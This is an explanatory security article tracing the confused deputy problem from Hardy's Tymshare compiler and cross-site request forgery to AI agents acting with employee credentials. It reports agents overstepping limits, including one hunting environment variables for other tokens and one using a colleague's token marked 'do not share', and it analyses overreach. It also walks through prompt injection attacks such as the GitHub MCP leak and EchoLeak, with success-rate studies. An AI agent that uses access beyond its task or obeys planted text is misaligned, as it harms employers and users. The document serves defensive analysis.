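# The confused deputy problem in AI agents that act with employee credentials

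## What is the confused deputy problem?

The confused deputy problem is a computer security flaw in which a program has authority for one purpose, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for another. Authority here means the technical ability to make a system do something. The program is called a deputy because it uses authority on behalf of someone else. Nobody steals a password, and the system's checks all work correctly, because the program does have the right to do what it does.

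Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper about a lost billing file. Security researchers have since found the same flaw in web browsers and, more recently, in AI agents, some of which use an employee's logins to do office and programming work.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy calls his account "a nearly true story". It took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold customers time on shared computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates the code a person writes into a form the machine can run. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX. A customer started it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT and could also name a file for optional debugging output.

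Tymshare's staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they changed the compiler to record statistics in a file, (SYSX)STAT. To let the compiler write to the SYSX directory, they gave it what Hardy calls "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its home directory.

SYSX also held (SYSX)BILL, the billing records. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the licence and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant harm, but the mechanism is the same either way.

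He argues that the compiler went wrong because it ran with authority from two sources and "serves two masters". The customer lent it her authority when she typed RUN, and Tymshare gave it more through the licence. The compiler was meant to write the statistics under the licence and the debugging output under the customer's authority, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using when it asked to open a file. The operating system allowed the write if either authority permitted it.

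| Source of authority | Customer's own files | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer who typed RUN | write | none | none |
| The compiler's licence | none | write | write |
| The compiler while it runs | write | write | write |

### Why the obvious repairs fail

Hardy finds problems with several versions of the fix most programmers would try, which is to have the compiler check the file name. Banning output to other directories would block people who had good reasons to send it there. Banning output to SYSX fails because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and because someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. Banning only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and somebody would have to edit the compiler whenever someone added a new one.

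The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence, which they did without changing that code. To notice the error, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Limiting the compiler's licence to (SYSX)STAT, the one file it needs, instead of the whole directory would reduce the damage but not solve the problem. The customer could still name (SYSX)STAT as her debugging file and wipe out the statistics. Hardy mentions only in a parenthesis that STAT needs protection too, but this point separates the confused deputy from the ordinary mistake of giving a program too many rights. Alan Karp, who works on AI agent safety, wrote in Mark Miller's mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026) that least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the rights it needs, solves other problems and has nothing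 to do with this one. That seems a little strong, since the narrower licence would have saved the billing records, and Tymshare would presumably have preferred to lose the statistics.

Tymshare then changed the operating system. A new system call (a request that a program makes to the operating system) let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could use the customer's authority to open the debugging file, and a request for (SYSX)BILL would then fail, as it should. This solved the compiler's problem, but some other applications needed more than two hats, the system had kinds of authority that did not concern files, and the changes spread into many parts of the system. The rule for opening a file had also been growing, and it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote it down. Every new permission made some safe program vulnerable,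 and every new restriction broke a program that had worked.

The deputy could also look up the requester's rights before it acts. Karp objects that the deputy often shouldn't know those rights, because company policy or a law such as HIPAA, the American health-privacy statute, may forbid it.

### Access lists and capabilities

Like Unix, Tymshare's system relied on access lists, which record who may do what to each file. When a program supplies a file name, the operating system checks whether that program may access the file. The name carries no rights, so anyone can type (SYSX)BILL, even without permission to access that file.

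In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the term ambient authority for authority that applies automatically to whatever a program tries, without the program stating which right it is using or for whom. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone with the right to pass. This is convenient as long as whoever has the right to pass also chooses the door. In Hardy's case, the compiler had permission to write to the file, but the customer chose which file it would write to.

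The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. Under Hardy's proposal, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for her debugging file when she started the program. The compiler would use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply, and typing the file's name wouldn't help because the compiler would no longer open files by name.

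Ordinary Unix has features that come close to this. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, puts a small launcher program with little authority in front of the compiler. The launcher opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a numbered handle to one open file. If the launcher has only the customer's rights and she asks for the billing file, the launcher cannot open it, so the compiler never gets a handle to it.

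Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities differ in how a program refers to a file. Many computer scientists have considered the two equivalent because both record the same table of who may do what, access lists by column and capabilities by row, but that table leaves out how files are referred to. With access lists, a file's name and the permission to use it are supplied separately, and somebody has to match them. In Hardy's story, the name came from the customer and the permission from Tymshare. Making the program choose among its permissions helps but is not enough, because a program that tries each one until something works is as easy to misdirect as the compiler was. If nobody could name a resource without also supplying the permission to use it, the customer could not have caused the loss of the billing file. Miller and colleagues concede that no security model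 stops people from writing bad programs.

Hardy also reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent access-list systems and performed very well. That claim calls for some caution because he was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability system KeyKOS. The big commercial systems did not adopt the capability approach. Miller and colleagues found that neither the standard Unix file system nor Windows NT's access lists tied names to permissions or made programs choose which authority to use.

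### The Trojan horse

Hardy also briefly mentions a related problem. When the customer typed RUN, she gave the compiler all of her authority, although it needed only a few of her files. A Trojan horse is a program that exploits this by doing the job she wanted while also using her rights to read, alter or delete whatever else she can reach.

In Tymshare's confused deputy problem, the compiler worked as intended, but a customer misdirected rights that belonged to the company. A Trojan horse instead abuses the customer's own rights when she makes an innocent request. Access lists allow both problems because the operating system checks only whether the running program has the right to do what it requests. An AI agent with an employee's logins gets her rights when she starts it, just as the compiler got the customer's.

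### A formal definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives the problem a compact definition. A privilege is a pair $(o, r)$, an operation $o$ on a resource $r$, and $Priv(p)$ is the set of privileges that a party $p$ holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user $U$, a deputy $D$ and a privilege $(o, r)$ such that:

1. $(o, r) \notin Priv(U)$: the user lacks the privilege;
2. $(o, r) \in Priv(D)$: the deputy has it;
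3. $U$ sends a request to $D$;
4. as a consequence of the request, $D$ executes $(o, r)$.

In the compiler example, $U$ is the customer, $D$ is the compiler, $o$ is writing and $r$ is the billing file, (SYSX)BILL. Only the compiler, not the customer, was allowed to write to that file. The compiler wrote to it because the customer named it as the destination for her debugging output.

Taken literally, though, the four conditions also cover normal use of the compiler. Every time a customer ran it, it wrote to (SYSX)STAT as a consequence of her request. The compiler had the right to write there and she did not, so all four conditions held, yet this was what Tymshare wanted. The billing file differs because the customer chose it. Karp's one-line definition includes this missing condition: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Gallo also adds designation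 later, as a refinement. Karp adds that people who work on AI agents often mistake the problem for a bug or a failure to check inputs. Tymshare's compiler had no bug in that sense, since it wrote debugging output to the file that the customer named, as it was designed to do.

### The same problem in the browser

Cross-site request forgery is an attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a command to another website where the visitor is logged in. *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Zeller and Felten, 2008) lists "Confused Deputy attacks" among its other names and explains how it works. Alice logs in to her bank, and the bank's site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data with a session number, which the browser then attaches to everything it sends to the bank. In the same browser, she opens a page that an attacker controls. The page contains an instruction to load an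 image whose address is actually a command to the bank. Her browser sends the command with the cookie attached. The bank carries it out because it has verified that the request came from Alice's browser and treats this as proof that Alice wanted it.

Zeller and Felten surveyed about ten popular websites and found serious vulnerabilities of this kind in four. At ING Direct, then the fourth-largest savings bank in the United States, an attacker could open a checking account in a customer's name, move her savings into it, add himself as a payee and send himself the money. The bank's encryption did not prevent this because the requests came from the customer's own browser. All four sites had fixed their vulnerabilities by October 2008. The *New York Times* fixed its flaw about a year after the researchers first reported it.

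The cookie is ambient authority because the browser adds it to the request no matter who caused the request. The usual fix is for the bank to put an unguessable secret in its own forms and refuse any command that arrives without it. The attacker does not know the secret, so the attacker's page cannot supply it. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* points out that this moves the site from ambient to explicit authority, because the secret now represents the right to make the request. Zeller and Felten also consider making the user re-enter her password for every request. They write that this would remove the danger in principle, but that people would find the site close to unusable in practice.

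Unlike in Hardy's story, the misdirected authority here belongs to the user, and the person who misdirects it is an outsider whose page she happened to open. Tyler Close argues in *ACLs don't* that access lists cannot decide such cases correctly, because the cases involve more than two parties and the information needed is lost between one message and the next.

The flaw is still common. The vulnerability database behind GCVE's *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* contains 14,995 vulnerabilities of this type. An entry from October 2026 describes one in Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building AI agents. Just by being visited by a developer, a website could start agent runs through the toolkit's local chat page.

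### AI agents and tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by issuing commands to software and reading the results. A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that runs in a loop. The program sends the model the task and a list of available commands, the model writes one of them, and the program runs it and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes the next command, and this repeats until the task is finished. For example, an employee might ask an agent to find last month's unpaid invoices and send each customer a reminder, then do other work while the agent searches the accounts system and writes the emails.

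A tool call is one command that an agent issues with specific values, such as a command to send a particular message and attachment to a particular address. The model only writes the call. The surrounding program executes it, using whatever credential the program has. A credential is a password, key, token or login session that a system accepts as proof of who is acting. If the credential is the employee's, the mail server records the email as hers. A tool call therefore resembles the compiler's request to open a file, because the name comes from one source and the authority from another. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states that a single action of this kind meets the confused deputy condition when the user who gave the task has no right to the resource but the agent does.

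## What changes when the deputy is an AI agent with an employee's access?

Hardy's compiler had rights from two sources, but many workplace AI agents have only an employee's rights. Inherited access is the authority an agent gets by running with an employee's credentials. It covers everything those credentials permit, however small the task the employee assigned.

### Where the access comes from

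Often the employee starts the agent on her own computer, in a session where she is already logged in. The operating system treats the agent like any other program she starts, so the agent can open her files, some of which hold credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists some typical ones: an SSH key for logging in to other machines, a personal access token for the code-hosting site GitHub, a login profile for a cloud provider and a token for publishing software packages. Other credentials may be in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to programs when they start.

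The employee doesn't have to decide to share any of this. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that a coding agent running in the user's environment on a laptop has the same access as the user, so it could find and use her secrets and logins. Ganesan calls such credentials bearer secrets because whoever holds one can use it from any machine for anything it permits.

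She can also grant the agent a token for a particular service, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to her account without sharing her password. An OAuth token has scopes, or categories of permitted action, such as reading files or sending email, and it usually expires. That is better than a permanent key in a file, but it seems to be the exception. Agents often reach services through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that provide tools to a model in a standard format. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

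An agent may also find more credentials while it works. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 Anthropic article about the company's coding agent, describes an agent that ran into a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes another agent that found a colleague's personal GitHub token in a shared file, under the comment "do not share", and used it to run a command. An agent's access can therefore grow during a task, so inspecting the token the employee granted is not enough to determine its limits.

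### Impersonation and delegation

When the agent uses one of these credentials, the server at the other end may or may not be able to tell that an agent is involved. RFC 8693, the internet standard that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues set out in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, separates two arrangements. Under impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies only the employee, and the server cannot distinguish the two. Under delegation, the agent keeps an identity of its own, and the token names both. The contents of a delegation token might include:

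```
{ "sub": "engineer@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "bug-sorting-agent" } }
```

Here "sub" is the subject, the person the agent acts for, and "act" is the actor, the program doing the work. An impersonation token would have a "sub" entry but no "act" entry.

A program gets a delegation or impersonation token by sending a request to the service that issues tokens. The request must include a token for the person and may include a second one that identifies the program. Without the second token, delegation is impossible. The issuing service may detect impersonation, but the standard does not require it to. An agent that uses a personal access token found on the employee's laptop skips this exchange, and the effect is the same as impersonation.

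When an agent impersonates an employee to read a file or post a comment, the server logs the action as hers, but with delegation it can log that a named agent acted on her behalf.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows that when agents work through people's accounts, the record can fail to distinguish the agents' actions from those of the account holders. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup with a three-person engineering team. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change to the main version of its code. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes, excluding those from automated update bots, and all of them formally met the rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent using Manji's GitHub account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji.

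Manji could tell from saved transcripts of the agents' sessions that an agent had submitted the approvals, but he couldn't tell who had decided to approve. Sometimes he had made the decision and an agent passed it on, and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent. Neither he nor GitHub recorded which had happened. A delegation token would have shown only who submitted the approval, not who decided. This is one small company's account of its own process, so the 27% is weak evidence about other companies, but the same gap in the record would exist anywhere that agents work through people's accounts.

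Employers can keep their own logs, but few developers seem to do so. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 41 of 203 developers (20%) said they logged or audited what their agents did.

GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot, leaves something closer to a delegation record. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), its saved changes list the agent as author and the person who assigned the work as co-author, with a link to the agent's session log. But there is no general convention for this. McGuinness's draft proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), notes that existing specifications provide building blocks such as the "act" entry but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token.

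Delegation also lets a server that can identify the agent apply a stricter rule to it than to the employee, for instance by allowing her, but not the agent, to delete files. This control is weaker when one agent hands work to another. The token can list the earlier agents in the chain, but Jones and colleagues require servers to consider only the current agent when deciding on access. The token also doesn't describe the task the employee gave the agent.

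### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an engineer has a token that can read a private repository, where her company keeps unreleased code, and write to a public repository, where anyone can file a bug report. (A repository is a shared store for a project's code.) She asks an agent, which runs with her token, to label the new bug reports and close duplicates. Ganesan lists a 2025 incident with much the same set-up.

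The agent comes to bug report 112 and decides to reply to it:

1. The model writes a tool call to post a comment, with three values: the public repository, report 112 and the text of the comment.
2. The program around the model attaches the engineer's token and sends the request to the server.
3. The server checks that the token is genuine and still valid, and looks up whose it is.
4. It checks that the engineer's account and the token's scopes allow comments in that repository.
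5. It posts the comment and records the engineer's account, the report and the time.

Now suppose the text of the comment is code that the agent has just read from the private repository. The server allowed the read because the engineer may read that code, and it goes through the same steps as before to post the comment. Each call is legitimate on its own, but together they publish the company's unreleased code under her name.

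The server has no information about what she asked the agent to do, where the comment's text came from, or what led the agent to write it. With an impersonation token, it cannot even distinguish the agent's comment from one she typed herself. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe that a check at the service is often based only on who holds the credential, with no information about the chain of people and programs behind the request.

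### Task scope

The missing fact is the task scope, which is what the employee asked for or would approve. It is usually much smaller than what her credentials permit. In the example, it differs from her permissions like this:

| Tool call | Does her token permit it? | Is it within the task scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Read a new bug report | yes | yes |
| Label a report, or close a duplicate | yes | yes |
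| Read private code to see whether someone has fixed the bug | yes | unclear |
| Close every report older than a year | yes | no |
| Post private code in a public comment | yes | no |
| Change the private code | no | no |

Access control already stops the attempt to change the private code. The misuse that matters here is a tool call that the employee's credentials permit but that falls outside her task scope. If $P$ is the set of permitted calls and $T$ is the set within the task scope, this misuse is any call $c$ with $c \in P$ and $c \notin T$.

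The sets have to contain whole calls, including their values, because a list of operations and resources is too coarse. The agent may need to write to the public repository to add a label, but it could use the same access to leak private code by pasting it in. OAuth scopes aren't this detailed. A scope that permits reading files doesn't specify the purpose, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients or when the task ends. Surapani and colleagues give "triage these tickets" as an example of an instruction that states a goal without setting limits a machine could check.

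*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* includes a function close to $T$. The function, $H_a$, takes an action, the steps so far and the user's objective, and returns 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 if it doesn't. $H_a$ is an ideal. The paper suggests that another language model could approximate the judgement, but might not make it consistently, especially when someone is trying to fool it.

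A more basic difficulty is that the engineer probably never considered whether the agent should look at the private code to see if a bug has a fix. If asked, she might say yes, or she might first want to know what the agent would do with the code. Part of the task's scope therefore depends on an answer she hasn't given.

### Five sources of misuse

Anthropic's article gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model. The salaries example in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* adds a fifth, in which a person without access to the company's personnel database asks an agent that has access to tell them everyone's pay. Any of the five could lead to the same comment on report 112.

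Outsiders can misdirect the agent through text it reads, which Anthropic calls prompt injection. For example, someone files a bug report that asks for the relevant private code, and the agent treats the request as an instruction.

A requester with less access is allowed to talk to the agent but lacks the agent's rights. For example, a contractor who can't open the private repository might ask the engineer's agent, through a team chat, to explain a fix on report 112 and include the code.

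An agent can overreach without an attacker. It may understand what the engineer wants, see that the private repository already contains a fix, and post it to help the people who reported the bug. Anthropic describes this as an agent trying to help but going beyond what the user would approve, and finds it hard to catch because the steps look like reasonable problem-solving.

In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about a fact. It might mistake the public repository for the company's internal copy and post the code there, thinking only colleagues can read it. Anthropic describes such errors as misjudging the "blast radius", or how much an action affects, as when an agent assumes a shared resource exists only for testing.

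Finally, a model might publish the code to serve a goal that nobody gave it. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, although it tests each model for it before release.

The server receives the same tool call with the same token in all five cases, and even the agent's full transcript may not show which case occurred. If the bug report contained a polite request for more detail and the agent answered with private code, a reader could attribute that to the outside text or to overreach by the agent.

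### Which of these are confused deputies?

Gallo formally defines a confused deputy as one that uses a privilege because a user who lacks it made a request. Here, the privilege is reading the private repository, and the deputy is the agent.

The contractor clearly fits. He cannot read the repository, but the agent can, and it reads the code because he asked. Whoever planted the bug report also fits, if text in a bug report counts as a request.

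With overreach, the engineer is the only person who asked for anything, and she is allowed to read the repository herself. If $E$ is the engineer and $D$ is an agent with exactly her access, then $Priv(D) = Priv(E)$. A confused deputy must have a privilege that the requester lacks, but no privilege is in $Priv(D)$ and not in $Priv(E)$, so the definition can't hold. The same reasoning applies to an honest mistake and to a model with its own goal.

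| Source of misuse | Who asked for something? | May that person read the private code? | Does the definition fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text | author of the bug report | no | yes |
| Requester with less access | contractor | no | yes |
| Overreach | engineer | yes | no |
| Honest mistake | engineer | yes | no |
| Model's own goal | engineer | yes | no |

The definition is harder to apply when the agent uses a credential it has found. A colleague's token gives the agent rights that the company never gave the engineer. Whether the definition fits then depends on whether a token counts as hers if she could have read it but had no legitimate reason to use it.

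The cases that don't fit the confused deputy pattern look more like the Trojan horse that Hardy mentioned, since the agent uses the engineer's own authority for something she didn't ask for. The resemblance is closest when the model has its own goal. In the other cases, nobody hid anything in the program, and it may be trying to do what she asked.

### The dispute over the label

Writers on agents disagree about how broadly the term "confused deputy" should apply. Gallo favours a general reading, in which Hardy's compiler is one example of a mismatch between an authority and the request that led to its use. In his model, a person making a request selects a subset $C_0$ of her privileges, and only that subset should accompany the request. If an agent is asked only to summarise a document, deleting a file is invalid whoever's credentials it holds. If this task scope, $C_0$, replaces the engineer's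 full privileges, the first condition of the definition becomes $(o, r) \notin C_0$. An overreaching or mistaken agent can then meet all the conditions, since the engineer's request set it going and it acted outside $C_0$. A model with its own goal remains a doubtful case, because it is hard to say that it acted as a consequence of her request.

This view has some merit, because an agent with a bare token cannot tell the server which task it is using the token for, much as Hardy's compiler could not specify which authority it was using. Anthropic also doesn't distinguish between the sources in its defence, and would block the action in all four of its cases.

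But Gallo's refinement, which requires the request to designate the target, supports the opposite conclusion. The overreaching agent chose the private code without the engineer or anyone else designating it. In Gallo's scheme, that looks more like a deputy acting on its own behalf, as the compiler did when it wrote its statistics, and such actions fall outside the limits of $C_0$. He leaves open how a system should decide when a program may start such an action.

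*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines a confused deputy as an agent that exceeds the rights of the authenticated user who started the task. It therefore treats outside text separately, and it has other categories for an agent that drifts from its task, one that misuses a legitimate ability, and one that pursues its own goals. This definition seems too narrow. A stranger who plants a sentence in a bug report gets private code through a program that is allowed to read that code, which is quite close to what Hardy described. Surapani and colleagues do count prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. Quarkslab, a security company, treats the injected text as only the means of attack and the missing permission check as the flaw.

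The label matters because it affects which fix a company chooses. Quarkslab's fix for a medical assistant that leaked other patients' records was to have the tool compare the patient number in each request with the logged-in user. An equivalent check on the contractor would stop him from getting the private code. It would not stop overreach, because it would check the engineer, who would pass. A company that files all five sources under "confused deputy" could easily install a check on the requester's rights and believe it had dealt with them all. The narrower use of the term, which includes outside text, is safer as long as nobody takes it to mean that the other sources matter less.

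### What Hardy's compiler did not have to deal with

Even where the old definition fits, the old case is simpler. Surapani and colleagues name three differences between the agent and the operating-system program.

An AI agent's decisions depend on the wording of its input and on chance. Tymshare's compiler behaved the same way every time, and a programmer could find the fault by reading the code. An agent might ignore a planted sentence on one run and follow a slightly different one on the next, so passing a test is weaker evidence that it will behave well again than it would be for a compiler. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues want systems to treat a model's choice of action as a proposal that something else must authorise.

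Authority also passes through more parties. At Tymshare, one operating system held both the customer's and the compiler's rights and decided what to allow. An agent's authority may pass from an employee to the company that set up the agent, then to a main agent, a second agent and an outside service. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The main agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The second agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the request. The service can confirm who is calling but cannot detect that the request came from an email.

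The last difference is how the harmful request arrives. Hardy's customer typed a file name where the compiler expected one, so an investigator would have known which input to check. An agent can pick up a harmful request from within a document, an email or a tool's output that it has to read to do its job. The engineer's agent has to read the bug reports to sort them, and the model receives her instruction and a stranger's sentence as parts of the same text.

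## How can text written by an outsider direct an employee's access?

In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a bug report, an email or a web page. The outsider doesn't need a company account or password, because the agent already has the employee's access.

### One sequence for orders and reading matter

A language model processes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the repository example, that sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the engineer's request and the results of each tool call, including the bug reports. The model writes its next tool call by predicting one likely token after another from the whole sequence.

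Developers put markers in the sequence to show where the engineer's message ends and a bug report begins, and they train the model to give her message more weight. But the markers are tokens like the rest, and the extra weight is only a tendency learned in training, which no separate program enforces.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in which someone types database code into a web form and a badly written site passes it to the database as part of a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no separate channel for text that it should only read. The NCSC lists defences that researchers are working on, such as detecting injection attempts, training models to put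 instructions above data, and marking the data, but the NCSC thinks they all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's conclusion that these attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

The NCSC suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, a security news site, adds that the traditional ways to fix a confused deputy don't apply to language models. That seems right for the model itself, but the software around it could still include checks. Hardy's own remedy was to change the operating system rather than the compiler.

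### Hardy's two masters, divided differently

Hardy's compiler got some authority from each of its two masters. The engineer's agent also takes direction from two people, the engineer and the stranger who writes a bug report, but all of its authority comes from the engineer. In this respect the agent is closer to Alice's browser, which attached her cookie to a command from an attacker's page.

The compiler could "switch hats" because it was clear which file name had come from the customer. An agent would first have to work out whose words had led it to an action, and a single action can depend on both the engineer and the outsider. The agent reads report 112 because of the engineer's request, then goes to the private repository because of the text in that report.

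Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, define the confused deputy for agents this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." They argue that a system is secure only if the agent can't exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, even when an attacker fully controls its output. Both work at VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, so they have a commercial interest in that standard. But the standard does follow from the NCSC's position, because a company that can't rely on the model to ignore planted text has to plan for the times when it doesn't.

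### From a bug report to a leak

Suppose the stranger puts a request for private code in report 112, and the agent follows it. The leak then takes five steps:

| Step | Who supplied what | Which check passed |
|---|---|---|
| A new report appears | The stranger wrote the text | Anyone may file a report in the public repository |
| The agent starts work | The engineer gave the task and her token | She may start the agent |
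| The agent reads the report | The engineer chose the task, and her token gave the right | She may read the public repository |
| The agent reads private code | The stranger's text chose the target, and her token gave the right | She may read the private repository |
| The agent posts the code in a comment | The stranger's text chose the content and the place, and her token gave the right | She may comment in the public repository |

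The stranger could have done most of this himself, since he can read the public reports and comment on them. He lacked only permission to read the private code, and the fourth step let him use the employee's permission. The fifth step put the result where he could see it.

Invariant Labs, which makes security tools for agents, demonstrated this kind of attack in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). The user's agent, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, reached GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories that held personal projects and sensitive information. They then filed a report containing planted instructions in the public repository, as any GitHub user could have done.

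The user asked the agent to look at the open reports in the public repository. The agent read them until it reached the planted one, then fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request, a proposed change to the code. Anyone could read the pull request because the repository was public. It included the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and details of the user's private repositories.

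Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs reports that many users choose to always allow them. No code in GitHub's server malfunctioned, and the researchers concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem on its own by changing the server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because it worked on the user's account.

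Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on repositories made for the purpose, and nobody outside the research team lost anything. The company also used the demonstration to advertise its own scanner and guard software. It gives no numbers for its claim that many off-the-shelf detectors miss the attack, so that claim deserves less weight than the demonstration. Later models resist planted text much better than Claude 4 Opus, which was new in May 2025, but the server would still accept the same calls from any model that made them.

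### An email to a workplace assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office work. When an employee asks it a question, it searches her mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history, and a language model writes an answer from what it finds. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but outsiders can add text to what it searches by emailing an employee.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, then the research arm of Aim Security, told Microsoft about a weakness they called EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it works. An outsider sends an employee an email containing planted instructions. She doesn't have to click on anything. When she later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, the search retrieves the email along with internal material, and the model follows the email's instructions. It puts sensitive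 information into a web address in its answer, and her software sends that information to the outsider's server when it displays the answer.

Microsoft's filter was meant to block planted instructions before they reached the model, but it missed this email. A filter can't reject every email that contains an instruction, because many ordinary business emails contain them. Ravia considers emails with planted instructions inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. He compares this email to a program with few rights that gets a privileged program to fetch protected data for it, which is essentially the confused deputy problem.

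Removing an agent's permission to send messages doesn't necessarily prevent a leak. Copilot could not send email on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), but the data still left because displaying an answer could involve contacting a server.

Reddy and Gujral date Microsoft's full fix for EchoLeak to May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair in that it worked on a product thousands of businesses used, though it was a demonstration with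 no known victim.

A company might not notice such a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so monitoring of the employee's browser or computer might never show the outgoing request. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. After EchoLeak, Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw that could expose data to outsiders in *CVE-2026-42824*, a notice it published after dealing with the flaw.

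*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post by Willison (2025), gives three conditions for leaks like these. The system must have access to private data, take in text that an attacker can write, and have some way to send data out. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and says he has seen attacks of this type on a dozen products. An agent with an office worker's logins will often meet all three conditions, because the job involves confidential files, incoming mail and replies.

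### How often models follow planted text

The demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models in a sandbox, an isolated test system. Each model's attempt rate is the share of trials counted as successes for the attacker, meaning that the model issued a forbidden tool call or revealed a unique marker that stood in for a secret. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models of the kind a company might choose for large volumes of work, and 0.189 for 15 flagship models.

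These figures count attempted calls, which the test system kept from having any outside effect. In a company, some other control might have stopped them. Individual models also varied widely around the averages. GPT-4o mini made the attempt in every trial and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none, while some flagships had high rates. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. He chose the cheaper group by cost and suitability, without information about which models companies run, so 0.603 isn't an estimate for the average workplace agent.

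The wording of the planted text made a large difference. In separate paired trials, Mellafe Zuvic compared crude demands for a dangerous action with text that presented the same action as part of the user's task. With the second wording, the attempt rate rose from 0.027 to 0.459 for Mistral Large and from 0.283 to 1.000 for GLM-4.7, though one model's rate fell in Spanish. The trials used one author's attacks, one delivery method and single-turn scenarios. Even so, they suggest that a model that ignores obvious attacks may attempt the same action when it looks like part of the user's task.

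*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants wrote their own attacks and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition, which had a $40,000 prize pool. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

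The attacks also had aims other than leaking data. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email, and text in a marketing message led the assistant to mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. Attacks like this misuse an employee's access without sending data to an outsider, so they don't need Willison's third condition.

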